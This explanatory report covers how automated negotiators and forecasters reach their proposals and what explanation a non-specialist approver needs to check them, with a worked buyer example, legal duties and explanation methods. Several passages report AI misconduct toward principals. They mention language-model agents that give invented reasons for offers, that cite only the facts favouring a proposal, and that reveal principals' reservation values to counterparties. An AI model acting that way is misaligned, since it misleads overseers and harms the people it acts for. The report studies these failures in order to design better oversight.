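# Explaining automated negotiators and forecasters to the people who approve their proposals

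## What do these agents propose, and what is the approver asked to approve?

Automated negotiators are programs that exchange offers with another party, called the counterparty, on behalf of a person or firm. Automated forecasters are programs that predict a quantity, such as next month's sales, or the chance that an event will happen. Companies use negotiators to buy from suppliers and forecasters to decide how much to make or stock. Often the program's output is only a proposal, which a person called the approver must accept, change or refuse before it binds anyone. The principal is the person or firm the program acts for, and the approver either is the principal or works for it.

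Approvers are buyers, planners, managers and private users, and few of them have studied bargaining theory or statistics. What they need to know about a proposal depends on how the program arrived at it.

### How a negotiating program arrives at an offer

A negotiation covers one or more issues, such as price or delivery date. An offer gives a value for every issue, so the other side can accept it as a complete deal. Under the alternating-offers protocol, two agents take turns making offers until one accepts. The literature review *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) describes this protocol as one of the better-known sets of negotiation rules.

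To compare offers, an agent needs a utility function, which is a rule that turns each possible deal into a number. In its simplest form, every issue gets a score between 0 and 1 and a weight, and the utility of a deal is the weighted sum of the scores.

An invented buyer will serve as the example from here on. The buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier over the unit price p, the time allowed for payment, and the number of units that the buyer commits to purchase. Its utility function is

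utility = 0.6 × (12 − p)/2 + 0.2 × payment score + 0.2 × commitment score

and it proposes $10.80 a unit, payment in 60 days and a commitment of 1,000 units.

| Issue | Possible values | Score for the buyer | Weight | Proposed | Adds to utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | $10 to $12 | 1 at $10, falling to 0 at $12 | 0.6 | $10.80 | 0.36 |
| Payment | 30, 60 or 90 days | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.2 | 60 days | 0.10 |
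| Commitment | 800, 1,000 or 1,200 units | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.2 | 1,000 units | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | | 0.56 |

The weights include a business judgement about how much longer credit is worth. Thirty more days to pay add 0.10 to the score, and so does a price cut of 33 cents. The agent therefore gives the same score to its proposal and to a deal at $11.13 with 90 days to pay. On 1,000 units, that second deal costs about $333 more for an extra month's credit on a $10,800 order, or roughly 3% a month. A finance manager would probably find that expensive, but couldn't detect it from the score of 0.56.

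The agent also has a reservation value, the lowest score at which it prefers a deal to no deal. For the buyer this is 0.50. If payment and commitment stay as proposed, the score falls to 0.50 at a price of $11.00, so the agent can concede up to 20 cents more on price.

How fast it gives them away depends on its concession strategy, the rule by which it lowers its demands as the negotiation goes on. A simple strategy sets a target score for each moment:

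target = 1 − (1 − r) × t^k

Here r is the reservation value, t is the share of the available time that has passed, and k is a number the designer picks. Suppose r is 0.50 and half the time has passed. An agent with k = 3 holds out for a deal worth 0.94. With k = 1 the target is 0.75, and with k = 1/3 it is 0.60. Some designs also discount utility over time, so the same deal scores lower the later it comes.

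Many different offers reach the same target, and the agent has to pick one. For the buyer, $10.80 with 60 days to pay scores 0.56, and so does $10.47 with 30 days. The supplier is more likely to accept the second offer if it cares a lot about early payment. Most agents therefore model the counterparty. *ChargingBoul* (2025), a description of one such agent, distinguishes a model of the opponent's preferences from a model of its bidding strategy. ChargingBoul estimates preferences from frequencies and updates the estimate with each bid it receives. The usual assumption in this method is that a party seldom gives way on what matters most to it. The resulting estimate is a guess from a handful of offers, and a counterparty can mislead the agent.

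The remaining part is the acceptance rule. Under a common one, the agent accepts when the counterparty's latest offer scores at least as well as the offer the agent would send next.

An offer of $10.80 can therefore have quite different causes, but the approver sees the same three numbers in each case. The deadline may be near and the target may have fallen, the model of the supplier may indicate that the supplier will trade price for something else, or somebody may have typed in the wrong weight three months ago.

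### Forecasts, and the planner who signs them off

A point forecast is a single predicted number. An interval forecast is a range and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. A forecast can also give the probability of an event, such as demand exceeding a certain level.

A point forecast alone doesn't show how far off it may be. The textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* illustrates this by applying the naïve method, which predicts that the last observed value will continue, to the Dow Jones share index. The point forecast is 3,830 for each of the next ten periods. The 80% interval runs from 3,802 to 3,858 for the first period and from 3,741 to 3,919 for the tenth, so it becomes about three times as wide while the point forecast stays the same.

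The buyer in the example also has a forecasting agent, which predicts demand of 1,100 units, with an 80% interval from 850 to 1,350. If the agent's stated probabilities are reliable, about eight in ten such intervals will contain the actual figure. An approver who hasn't studied statistics may well misread the range as hard limits, or wrongly assume that every number within it is equally likely.

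Companies seldom use computer-generated forecasts unchanged. In the most common routine, a computer system produces the initial forecasts and the company's demand planners then change them, ostensibly to allow for exceptional circumstances (Nikolopoulos and colleagues, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*). These changes, called adjustments, are the most frequent way human judgement enters forecasting, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners had adjusted 75% of them, which Fildes and Goodwin considered far too many.

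In *Phorecaster 365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) set out a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting in which a planner reviews each forecast before the system publishes it. They point out that recorded sales understate demand whenever a product was out of stock, so someone has to state whether the planner is seeing a forecast of sales or of demand. They also separate the forecast from the order. A planner who approves a prediction of 1,100 units has not yet agreed to buy 1,100 units, because the order also depends on stock in hand, delivery times and expiry dates. The system keeps the original value next to any signed adjustment, so that nobody later blames the model for a planner's change or credits the model with it. The paper presents only a design, parts of which Kazemzadeh and Naderi tried on synthetic data, and they claim no benefit in practice.

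### What changes when the agent is a language model

In the programs described so far, a technician can look up the numbers that make up the utility function and the reservation value. Agents built on large language models, the software behind chatbots, may not contain any such numbers. The principal describes what it wants in ordinary language, and the model reads the counterparty's messages and replies. These instructions replace the utility function, but the model may not follow them consistently.

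In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models bargain with each other over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations, with a buyer who knew more about demand than the seller did. Although the instructions included the payoff formulas, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations. The figure was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A conventional agent with a correctly set reservation value would refuse every such contract, because it checks each offer against that value. Liang and Xu conclude that firms using weaker models need an automatic profit check. That seems right, and the check would also spare the approver arithmetic that software does better.

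With stronger models, the approver has to judge subtler problems. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises earlier work that found language models to be generally capable negotiators, but it describes them as conservative: they concede on trades where a human would hold out, and a persistent counterparty can exploit them. The resulting deal is profitable but worse than it had to be, so checking that it makes a profit won't reveal the problem.

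Language models now also do some of the planner's work. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model agent at the travel company Trip.com that adjusts forecasts. A conventional forecasting model first produces a baseline from past sales, and the agent then revises it using holidays, earlier years and other outside information. The agent can make changes only through a few permitted operations, such as multiplying all values in a date range or replacing the value on a given day. The system logs each change and keeps the original baseline.

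Liao and colleagues tried this on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route around the Spring Festival of 2026. During the holiday, the baseline forecast was off by 263% of actual sales on average, because it assumed the busy pre-holiday level would continue, but sales slumped. The revised forecast was off by 33%. Results from one route and one holiday are weak evidence that the method would be accurate elsewhere. Planners used to adjust forecasts for special events themselves, but here they would approve adjustments that software has already made.

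### What approvers know, and where approval can sit

The main argument for having a person approve proposals is that the person may know things the agent does not. A planner may have heard that a large customer is about to leave, or a buyer may remember that a supplier delivered late twice last winter. *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) cites earlier research for the view that such contextual information is the main reason judgement sometimes beats statistical models. It adds that past data cannot reveal the effect of a break with the past.

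But approvers also adjust forecasts for worse reasons. In a conference abstract, Fildes and Goodwin mention a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Private knowledge helps only when the approver can tell what the agent has left out. A planner who raises the forecast because of a promotion does harm if the software has already allowed for it, and this mistake is more likely with agents like the one at Trip.com.

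It also matters when the approver gets to use that knowledge. There are three places where approval can sit.

In one arrangement, the approver fixes the agent's mandate beforehand and the agent closes deals within it. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace that the AI company ran for employees in its San Francisco office, worked this way. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees had $100 each, and that the language model Claude interviewed them about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their target prices and their preferred bargaining style. Agents then did the haggling. This arrangement saves the most time, but the approver has to judge instructions before knowing their consequences, which can be large. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the stated cost of delay accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design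 could explain in how the two sides split the gains, which is more than most managers would guess.

**Approving each offer** lets the approver stop a bad concession before the counterparty sees it, which is valuable because an offer is hard to take back once sent. But reviewing every offer demands a lot of attention. The language models in Liang and Xu's study needed about three rounds per negotiation, which is manageable for one contract but impractical for a firm that negotiates with thousands of suppliers, as Walmart does with agents from the company Pactum. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes the same problem in the company's programming tool, Claude Code, where users sometimes tune out repeated permission requests. Anthropic responded by letting users review and edit a whole plan in advance, which in effect moves approval back towards the mandate.

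The approver may be asked to approve **the final deal**, after the agent has bargained freely. The approver then makes only one decision and can see all the terms. But by then the agent has shown the counterparty how much it is willing to concede, and rejecting the deal may mean getting no deal at all.

Firms can, for instance, set a price ceiling in the mandate and also require a signature at the end for any contract above a certain value. Similarly, a planner can let small routine forecasts through automatically and inspect only the unusual ones.

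### The buyer's decision

The invented buyer approves each offer. The screen shows the proposal ($10.80, 60 days and 1,000 units), its utility of 0.56, and the reservation value of 0.50. It also shows the demand forecast of 1,100 units, with an interval from 850 to 1,350. The supplier is waiting for an answer.

All these numbers are correct, but the buyer can do little with them. A score of 0.56 could be very good or poor, depending on what the supplier would have accepted. Although the commitment of 1,000 units is below the forecast, the interval implies about a 30% chance that demand will fall short of it and leave the buyer with surplus stock, if forecast errors follow a normal distribution. The chance would be about 6% for a commitment of 800 units and about 70% for 1,200. The negotiating agent gives commitments of 800, 1,000 and 1,200 units evenly spaced scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, without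 using the forecast.

Before approving, the buyer would want to know why the price is $10.80 when an opening at $10.50 was possible, what the supplier would have to give in return for a larger commitment, and whether the forecast already accounts for the customer who called yesterday to cancel. If the agent gives a reason for any of this, the buyer would also want to know whether that reason actually produced the offer.

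## What would make an explanation adequate for an approver who is not a specialist?

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on what the approver needs it for. The buyer has several questions about the $10.80 offer, and an explanation that answers one of them well may not help with the rest.

### What the approver may need an explanation for

An explanation can serve at least five purposes, listed here with a question that the buyer might ask in each case.

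| Purpose | The buyer's question |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system | How does the agent decide when to lower its demands? |
| Checking this proposal | Should the firm accept $10.80, 60 days and 1,000 units? |
| Contesting it | If the offer looks wrong, which input needs correcting? |
| Learning | How much does this supplier care about early payment? |
| Accepting responsibility | If the contract goes badly, will there be a good reason on file for having signed it? |

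Research on forecasting software has long recognised some of these purposes. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) lists three goals for explanations from a decision support system (DSS), which is software that advises the person who decides. The goals are to explain advice that looks odd, to supply knowledge the user needs for the task, and to help the user learn from the system. The paper also cites research showing that people take advice both to judge better and to share the blame with an adviser. An explanation can help with blame without improving anyone's judgement, because having written reasons on file protects the buyer even if nobody checked them.

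The buyer can learn how the agent works in a training session and can study past negotiations at any time, but has to check a proposal while the supplier waits. Checking is also the main reason for having an approver. An explanation that doesn't help with it is therefore inadequate for an approver, even if it serves the other purposes well.

### True explanations and clear ones

An obvious standard is that an explanation should accurately represent the process that produced the output, which researchers call being faithful. Suppose the designer of the buyer's agent chose k = 1 and 88% of the negotiating time has passed, so the target score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56. A faithful explanation of the offer would be that the target has fallen to 0.56 and that, from all the deals with that score, the agent picked the one its model of the supplier rated most acceptable. Gönül and colleagues call such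 an account a trace. Software can generate traces as a by-product of its calculations, so they are the simplest explanations to build and the most common.

This trace is short and accurate, but the buyer can't tell from it whether $10.80 is a good price, because the agent would aim for the same score even if the supplier were willing to accept $10.40.

A faithful explanation can also be too long to use. Suppose the forecast of 1,100 units comes from a linear model, which multiplies each of 200 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. A printout of the 200 weights and inputs explains the forecast completely. The buyer could redo the sum, but this would confirm only the arithmetic. The buyer would still not know whether demand is likely to be near 1,100, or whether the customer who cancelled yesterday is still included in input 143. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use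 a similar example. They accept that the weights of a large linear model give some insight into how it reached a decision, but consider it infeasible to verify the decision that way.

An explanation also has to be understandable. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of explainability that requires both accuracy and ease of understanding. It describes what tends to go wrong when engineers hand a model over to its users. The engineers supply a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent, but the decision-makers wanted to know why one variable matters more than another, how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data. Engineers may not notice this gap. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) argues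 that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge which explanations are useful to lay people.

Clarity alone is a poor standard, however. The agent might write, "Steel costs have risen by 4%, so $10.80 is fair." Any buyer would understand this, but the agent has no data on steel and set its price based on how much time had passed. Language models produce such sentences easily, and the reasons they give don't always match what produced their answers.

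A designer who wants planners to find the explanation of a forecast clear and satisfying may be tempted to add a cause that the model never used. Miller's survey found that people are more satisfied by causes than by probabilities or statistical relationships. A planner would rather hear that customers are restocking after the summer than that sales in one month tend to resemble sales in the month before. But many forecasting models contain only statistical relationships.

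### The comparison the approver has in mind

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to learn how people explain things to each other. The main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. They also rarely expect a complete list of causes and are content with one or two.

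*Explainable AI* (2017), a paper by Miller and colleagues, takes up the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that answering "why this rather than that?" requires only the difference between the two cases. This makes the explainer's work easier, because the explanation can leave out everything the cases have in common.

The buyer wanted to know why the agent proposed $10.80 when it could have opened at $10.50. With the other terms unchanged, a price of $10.50 scores 0.65. The agent's target was 0.65 when 70% of the time had passed, and it has since dropped to 0.56. A good answer would be, "The agent held out for deals as good as $10.50 until 70% of the time had gone. Now 88% has gone, and it is settling for less." The buyer can follow this without seeing the weights or a model of the supplier, and can act on it by extending the deadline if it is only an internal one.

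A different comparison needs a different answer. If the buyer asks why the offer has 60 days to pay rather than 30, the answer is that the agent chose between equally scored deals based on a guess about what the supplier wants, and the clock is irrelevant. If the buyer asks why the commitment is 1,000 units rather than 800, the answer is that 800 units would have scored the same at a price of $11.13. The software must either infer which comparison the buyer has in mind or let the buyer specify it.

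Many existing methods choose the foil by a technical rule, such as taking the most similar case with a different result. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should instead be the decision-maker's own likely reasoning. The paper also warns against confusing contrastive explanations, which give the difference between two outcomes, with counterfactual ones, which give a small change in the inputs that would have led to another outcome. One counterfactual explanation is that the agent would still be asking for the equivalent of $10.50 if only 70% of the time had passed.

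*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports an objection to the contrastive account from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could accommodate the ones that are. This dispute matters little to an approver, who may well have a comparison in mind even if Ruben is right.

A more serious problem is that Miller's account describes what people ask for and find satisfying, and people can ask about the wrong thing. The buyer is thinking about the price, but the worst part of the offer may be the commitment to buy 1,000 units, because a customer has since cancelled. A perfect explanation of the $10.50 price would satisfy the buyer without drawing attention to that commitment.

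### Explanations that the approver can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. Their main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that there is a way through, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall.

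To support the argument, they collected 29 results from published experiments and noted whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In their judgement, the explanation let the person verify the AI's recommendation in five cases, and the team did better in all five. In the other 24 cases the team did better only three times, and in those three it also did better when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation. The failures included predictions of share prices and apartment prices, the tasks on the list most like the buyer's forecast.

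The striking split makes Fok and Weld's theory plausible but doesn't really test it. They sorted the experiments themselves after the results were known, and the five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with a right answer.

The proposals an approver reviews seldom have an answer that anyone can look up. Nobody can verify in March that April's demand will be 1,100 units, and Fok and Weld acknowledge that chance limits what verification can achieve. The buyer also can't verify that the supplier would have refused $10.60. But verification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that a drawing of 90% of the path through the maze might still help, because it makes checking easier.

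The buyer can check a proposal's inputs even without being able to check the proposal as a whole. Suppose the screen lists the largest customers included in the forecast, and one of them, listed at 150 units, cancelled by phone yesterday. The buyer remembers the call and can spot the mistake without using any statistics. Subtracting the 150 units lowers the forecast from 1,100 to 950. If the uncertainty stays the same, the chance that demand will fall short of the 1,000 units committed rises from about 30% to about 60%.

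If the screen also showed the agent's rate of 33 cents a unit for 30 extra days of credit, the finance department could compare it with what the bank charges.

Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where a person must decide which exit has the shortest path. They expect that drawing only the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help, because the person would have nothing to compare it with, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They haven't tested this, but it fits the buyer's situation well. Seeing three deals that score 0.56, such as the proposal, $10.47 with 30 days to pay, and $11.13 with a commitment of 800 units, would show the buyer that the agent gives the same score to deals that the firm may value very differently.

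Fok and Weld think an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant for a single decision. Suppose the agent writes that $10.80 is below the $11.10 the firm paid last year. The comparison is relevant to the decision, and the buyer can confirm it from an old invoice, even if the agent never looked at last year's price.

That is partly right, but approvers see many proposals from the same agent. A buyer who wrongly concludes that the agent compares its offers with past prices will trust it to do so the next time the market falls. Fok and Weld concede that faithful explanations may help a person understand a system's abilities over time. An agent that is free to cite any true fact can also cite only those that favor its proposal. Verifiability is the better standard for deciding on today's offer, but faithfulness becomes more important the longer the approver works with the agent.

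### Measuring whether approvals get better

All these standards describe the explanation, but the firm cares about whether the buyer approves the right proposals. Finding that out requires measuring how approvers decide with and without the explanation.

Judging whether an explanation is adequate requires two rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of bad proposals that approvers accept, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of good proposals that they accept. Both are needed because an approver could get an unsafe approval rate of zero by refusing every proposal, or a legitimate approval rate of 100% by accepting every proposal.

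To weigh the two rates against each other, the firm needs to know what the mistakes cost. Compared with letting every proposal through without review, the net value of a review per proposal is

net value = q × c × L − (1 − q) × f × G − k

Here q is the share of proposals that are bad, c is the share of bad proposals the approver catches, and L is the loss avoided by each catch. The share of good proposals the approver refuses is f, the loss from each of those refusals is G, and the loss from the review itself, including the approver's time and any delay, is k. The unsafe approval rate is 1 − c, and the legitimate approval rate is 1 − f.

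Suppose one proposal in ten is bad, catching a bad one saves $2,000, and refusing a good one costs $500. These figures are invented, as are the rates and review costs in the table.

| What the approver does | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Share of all proposals approved | Cost of review | Net value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0 | $0 |
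| Refuses everything unread | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 | −$250.00 |
| Reviews without an explanation | 60% | 95% | 91.5% | $15 | $42.50 |
| Reviews with a persuasive explanation | 75% | 99% | 96.6% | $15 | $30.50 |
| Reviews with a checkable explanation | 40% | 95% | 89.5% | $25 | $72.50 |

The persuasive explanation raises approvals of both good and bad proposals, and the firm loses $12 per proposal compared with giving no explanation. The checkable explanation takes longer to use and leads to fewer approvals, but it is worth $30 more per proposal than no explanation. This order could change with other numbers. For example, if bad proposals were rare and mistaken refusals expensive, the persuasive explanation might be worth more than none.

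With the checkable explanation, review pays for itself only if more than about 4% of proposals are bad.

The formula's inputs need careful definition, starting with "bad". For approvals, a workable definition of a bad proposal is one that a well-informed approver would have refused at the time. A firm can test using this definition by planting proposals with known faults, such as a forecast that includes a customer who has left. A bad outcome isn't enough to show that a proposal was bad. If demand comes in at 800 units, the forecast of 1,100 may still have been sound, because one outcome in five should fall outside an 80% interval. Fok and Weld make the same point with two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so grading by outcome would make following the advice right in one case and wrong in the other. They prefer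 to ask whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

The loss avoided also depends on what the approver does after refusing. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who use an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let them detect every error. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. When they reject the AI's answer they have to find their own, so Avery ends up with 82% correct and Blake with 55%, even though both judge the AI's answers perfectly. Similarly, a buyer who refuses a bad offer and then drafts a worse one has avoided no loss, and a planner can spot a real fault in a forecast and overcorrect it.

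### Why trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes

Neither trust in the agent nor satisfaction with the explanation appears in the formula, though asking approvers about them is much easier than measuring how often they accept bad proposals. More trust will probably make approvers accept more proposals, both good and bad. That lowers both f and c, and the firm may gain or lose. Of the explanations in the table, the persuasive one would very likely earn the highest trust scores.

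Fok and Weld cite experiments in which explanations made people find the AI more useful and feel more confident, but did not necessarily improve their decisions. In some experiments, just having an explanation raised trust. Approvers may also rate an explanation highly because they can use it to defend their decision if the deal fails.

Counting acceptances has the same weakness. Gönül and colleagues gave business students forecasts with explanations of different length and confidence, measured how much the students changed the forecasts, and treated smaller changes as a sign of a more effective explanation. This is a reasonable measure of persuasion, which is how their paper presents it, and persuasion was a natural interest when users often ignored good advice from software. But a forecast that includes a customer who has left should be changed, and this measure would count an explanation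 that discouraged the change as a success.

### What the law requires

Under the law of agency in common-law countries, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the person or firm they act for any facts that matter to the agent's task. Courts generally treat software as a tool rather than a legal agent, so the duty falls on people. An employee who approves contracts owes this duty to the firm, but can't pass on facts missing from the screen.

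The terms of a deal may leave out important facts. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests negotiating software against five duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Liu ran 17 language models through simulated consumer negotiations, and 48% of the agreements they reached involved a breach of at least one duty. The rate at which models revealed the principal's reservation value ranged from 2% to 80% of negotiations.

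The simulated counterparty exploited this by offering exactly that value. When Liu added one such sentence to the messages of a simple rule-based agent, its average share of the achievable gain fell from 0.70 to zero. Liu describes this counterparty as harsher than today's language models, which often fail to use what they learn. A buyer would still want to know that the agent had told the supplier it could pay up to $11.00, and no explanation based on the utility function would include this. Liu's measure of candour wouldn't detect the omission either, because it counts only cases where the agent asks its principal to approve an amount that the counterparty hasn't offered.

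Data protection law gives rights to the person affected by a decision. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment.

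The judgment requires a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted by the data protection site datenschutz-notizen, so an invented reason would not meet the requirement, however clear it was. The Court also held that handing over an algorithm isn't enough, so providing the 200 weights alone would not be adequate either. It suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

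The buyer in the example can't use this right. It belongs to individuals, not to companies such as a parts supplier. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of a person's data and have legal or similarly serious effects on that person. It could become relevant if a firm's agent negotiated payment plans with private customers based on their credit profiles. The right doesn't apply when a person genuinely makes the decision, but signing without thought probably doesn't count as deciding.

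The EU AI Act comes closest to describing the approver's situation, in three articles about systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override it. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

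Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

The part of the Act containing Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the article covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules for classifying those systems start in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

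Ordinary procurement and sales forecasting appear to fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and neither activity is among them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive. They place forecasts of energy demand and of electricity grid imbalances outside it, although they acknowledge that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect the grid's stability. The guidelines are a draft and don't bind the courts.

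The exceptions concern people. According to the European Commission, software that evaluates tenders is high-risk if it in effect selects or evaluates a self-employed person rather than the offer, but not merely because a sole trader might submit a tender. An agent that ranked freelance designers before negotiating with them could therefore be high-risk, and adding a human approver would not change that classification. Vendors can also bring a product under the rules through their marketing. If they advertise an agent for all kinds of negotiation and don't clearly exclude the high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose.

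One duty in the AI Act does apply to the buyer's firm. Article 4 requires organisations that use AI systems of any class to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, and firms no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The firm must still do something to help the buyer understand AI, but the Act doesn't require anyone to explain the $10.80.

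## How can an agent's offer be explained?

There are four main ways to explain a negotiating agent's offer. Software can divide the offer's score among the issues, work out which changes would make a deal acceptable, simulate what would have followed a different offer, or describe the strategies the two sides seem to use. Researchers developed most of these methods for conventional agents, which have an explicit numerical utility function and reservation value.

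### Dividing the score among the issues

Suppose the supplier's last offer was $11.20 a unit, payment in 90 days and a commitment of 1,200 units. The buyer's agent scores this offer at 0.44, below its reservation value of 0.50, and responds with a proposal it scores at 0.56. Because the utility function is a weighted sum, each issue's contribution to the 0.12 difference is its weight multiplied by the change in its score.

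| Issue | Supplier's offer | Agent's offer | Weight × change in score | Equivalent change in unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | $11.20 | $10.80 | 0.6 × 0.2 = +0.12 | 40 cents better |
| Payment | 90 days | 60 days | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 | 33 cents worse |
| Commitment | 1,200 units | 1,000 units | 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10 | 33 cents better |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.56 | +0.12 | 40 cents better |

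This breakdown needs only the agent's weights and scores. The last column converts each share into price, because a buyer can judge 33 cents a unit far more easily than 0.10 points of utility.

A table can show every issue's share when a contract has three issues. For longer contracts, one option is to show only the largest shares, as in earlier work described in Labreuche and Fossier's *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*. Their own example is a maritime patrol commander who must decide quickly whether to intercept a ship and wants the main reason for its priority score rather than a proof.

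The comparison can also be made through trades. In *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015) propose explaining a recommendation as a series of swaps. The buyer's case needs only one. Giving up 30 days of credit in return for committing to 200 fewer units leaves the score unchanged, and after that swap the only remaining difference is that the agent's offer is 40 cents cheaper than the supplier's. A buyer who wouldn't make that swap has a reason to object. Belahcene and colleagues show that in general there is no limit to the length of such a series.

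The arithmetic is harder when issues interact. Long credit might matter more on a large order, because there is more stock to finance. Suppose the agent therefore adds a bonus of 0.06 for 90 days' credit combined with 1,200 units. The supplier's offer now scores 0.50, and moving to the agent's offer forfeits the bonus. The lost 0.06 counts against whichever term changes first, payment or commitment. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, averages over every possible order. It gives −0.13 to payment, +0.07 to commitment and, as before, +0.12 to price. Labreuche and Fossier extend this rule to criteria arranged in a hierarchy. The shares still add up to the difference between the two offers' scores, but the buyer can no longer check them by multiplying a weight by a score.

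A breakdown also depends on what the offer is compared with. Almost any proposal looks good next to the supplier's opening demand, so a designer who wants more approvals can choose a flattering comparison. The table also doesn't show what else the supplier would have accepted. Oddly, it does show that the agent is asking for only 60 days' credit when the supplier has already offered 90. The agent's model of the supplier explains why, but that model isn't part of the score.

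### Finding the change that would matter

If the supplier insisted on payment in 30 days, with the price still at $10.80 and the commitment at 1,000 units, the deal would score 0.46. The agent would refuse it, since that is below 0.50. To find the price at which 30 days becomes acceptable, the software solves

0.6 × (12 − p)/2 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.50

which gives about $10.67. So the buyer might read, "Payment in 30 days would be acceptable only at about $10.67 or less."

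"Acceptable" could refer to either of two thresholds here. At $10.67 the deal is barely better than no deal, but the agent is currently holding out for 0.56, which would require a price of $10.47 with 30 days' credit. An explanation that doesn't specify which threshold it uses can mislead the buyer by 20 cents.

The same method also works on the supplier's offer. Lowering the commitment from 1,200 to 1,000 units would raise the offer's score from 0.44 to 0.54. The agent would still refuse the revised offer now, but it would accept it once 92% of the negotiating time had passed, when its target would have fallen to 0.54. This gives a buyer on the phone with the supplier one specific term to negotiate.

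Counterfactuals are easy to add to an existing agent because the software only has to score deals that nobody has proposed. But there are many possible counterfactuals, so the software must choose which to display. For example, cutting the supplier's price to $11.00 would also bring its offer up to the limit, as would many combinations of smaller changes. Counterfactuals of this kind don't predict what the supplier would agree to.

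### Playing out the deal the approver prefers

When the buyer asks, "Why not that deal?", the best answer may be that the supplier would refuse it and the firm would end up with something worse. In *‘Why Didn’t You Allocate This Task to Them?’*, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2024) developed explanations of this type for dividing work within a team. Their program, AITA (Artificially Intelligent Task Allocator), has information on how burdensome each task is for each person and how each division of the tasks affects the team's performance.

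AITA chooses its proposal by simulating a negotiation in which the parties, including AITA itself, take turns proposing a division of the tasks. Each party proposes the division that is least burdensome to it among those not yet proposed. If anyone rejects a proposal, the next party makes another. AITA uses backward induction, starting from the last possible proposal and checking at each step whether each party would do better to accept or to continue. This leads to a division that no party can improve on for itself by holding out.

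A team member who objects names a different division, and AITA responds as follows:

1. Start a new simulated negotiation with the objector's division, leaving out AITA's original proposal.
2. Check whether the other parties would accept it. A party accepts a division that costs it no more than the one it expects to get from negotiating.
3. If any party rejects it, let the next party propose the remaining division that costs that party least.
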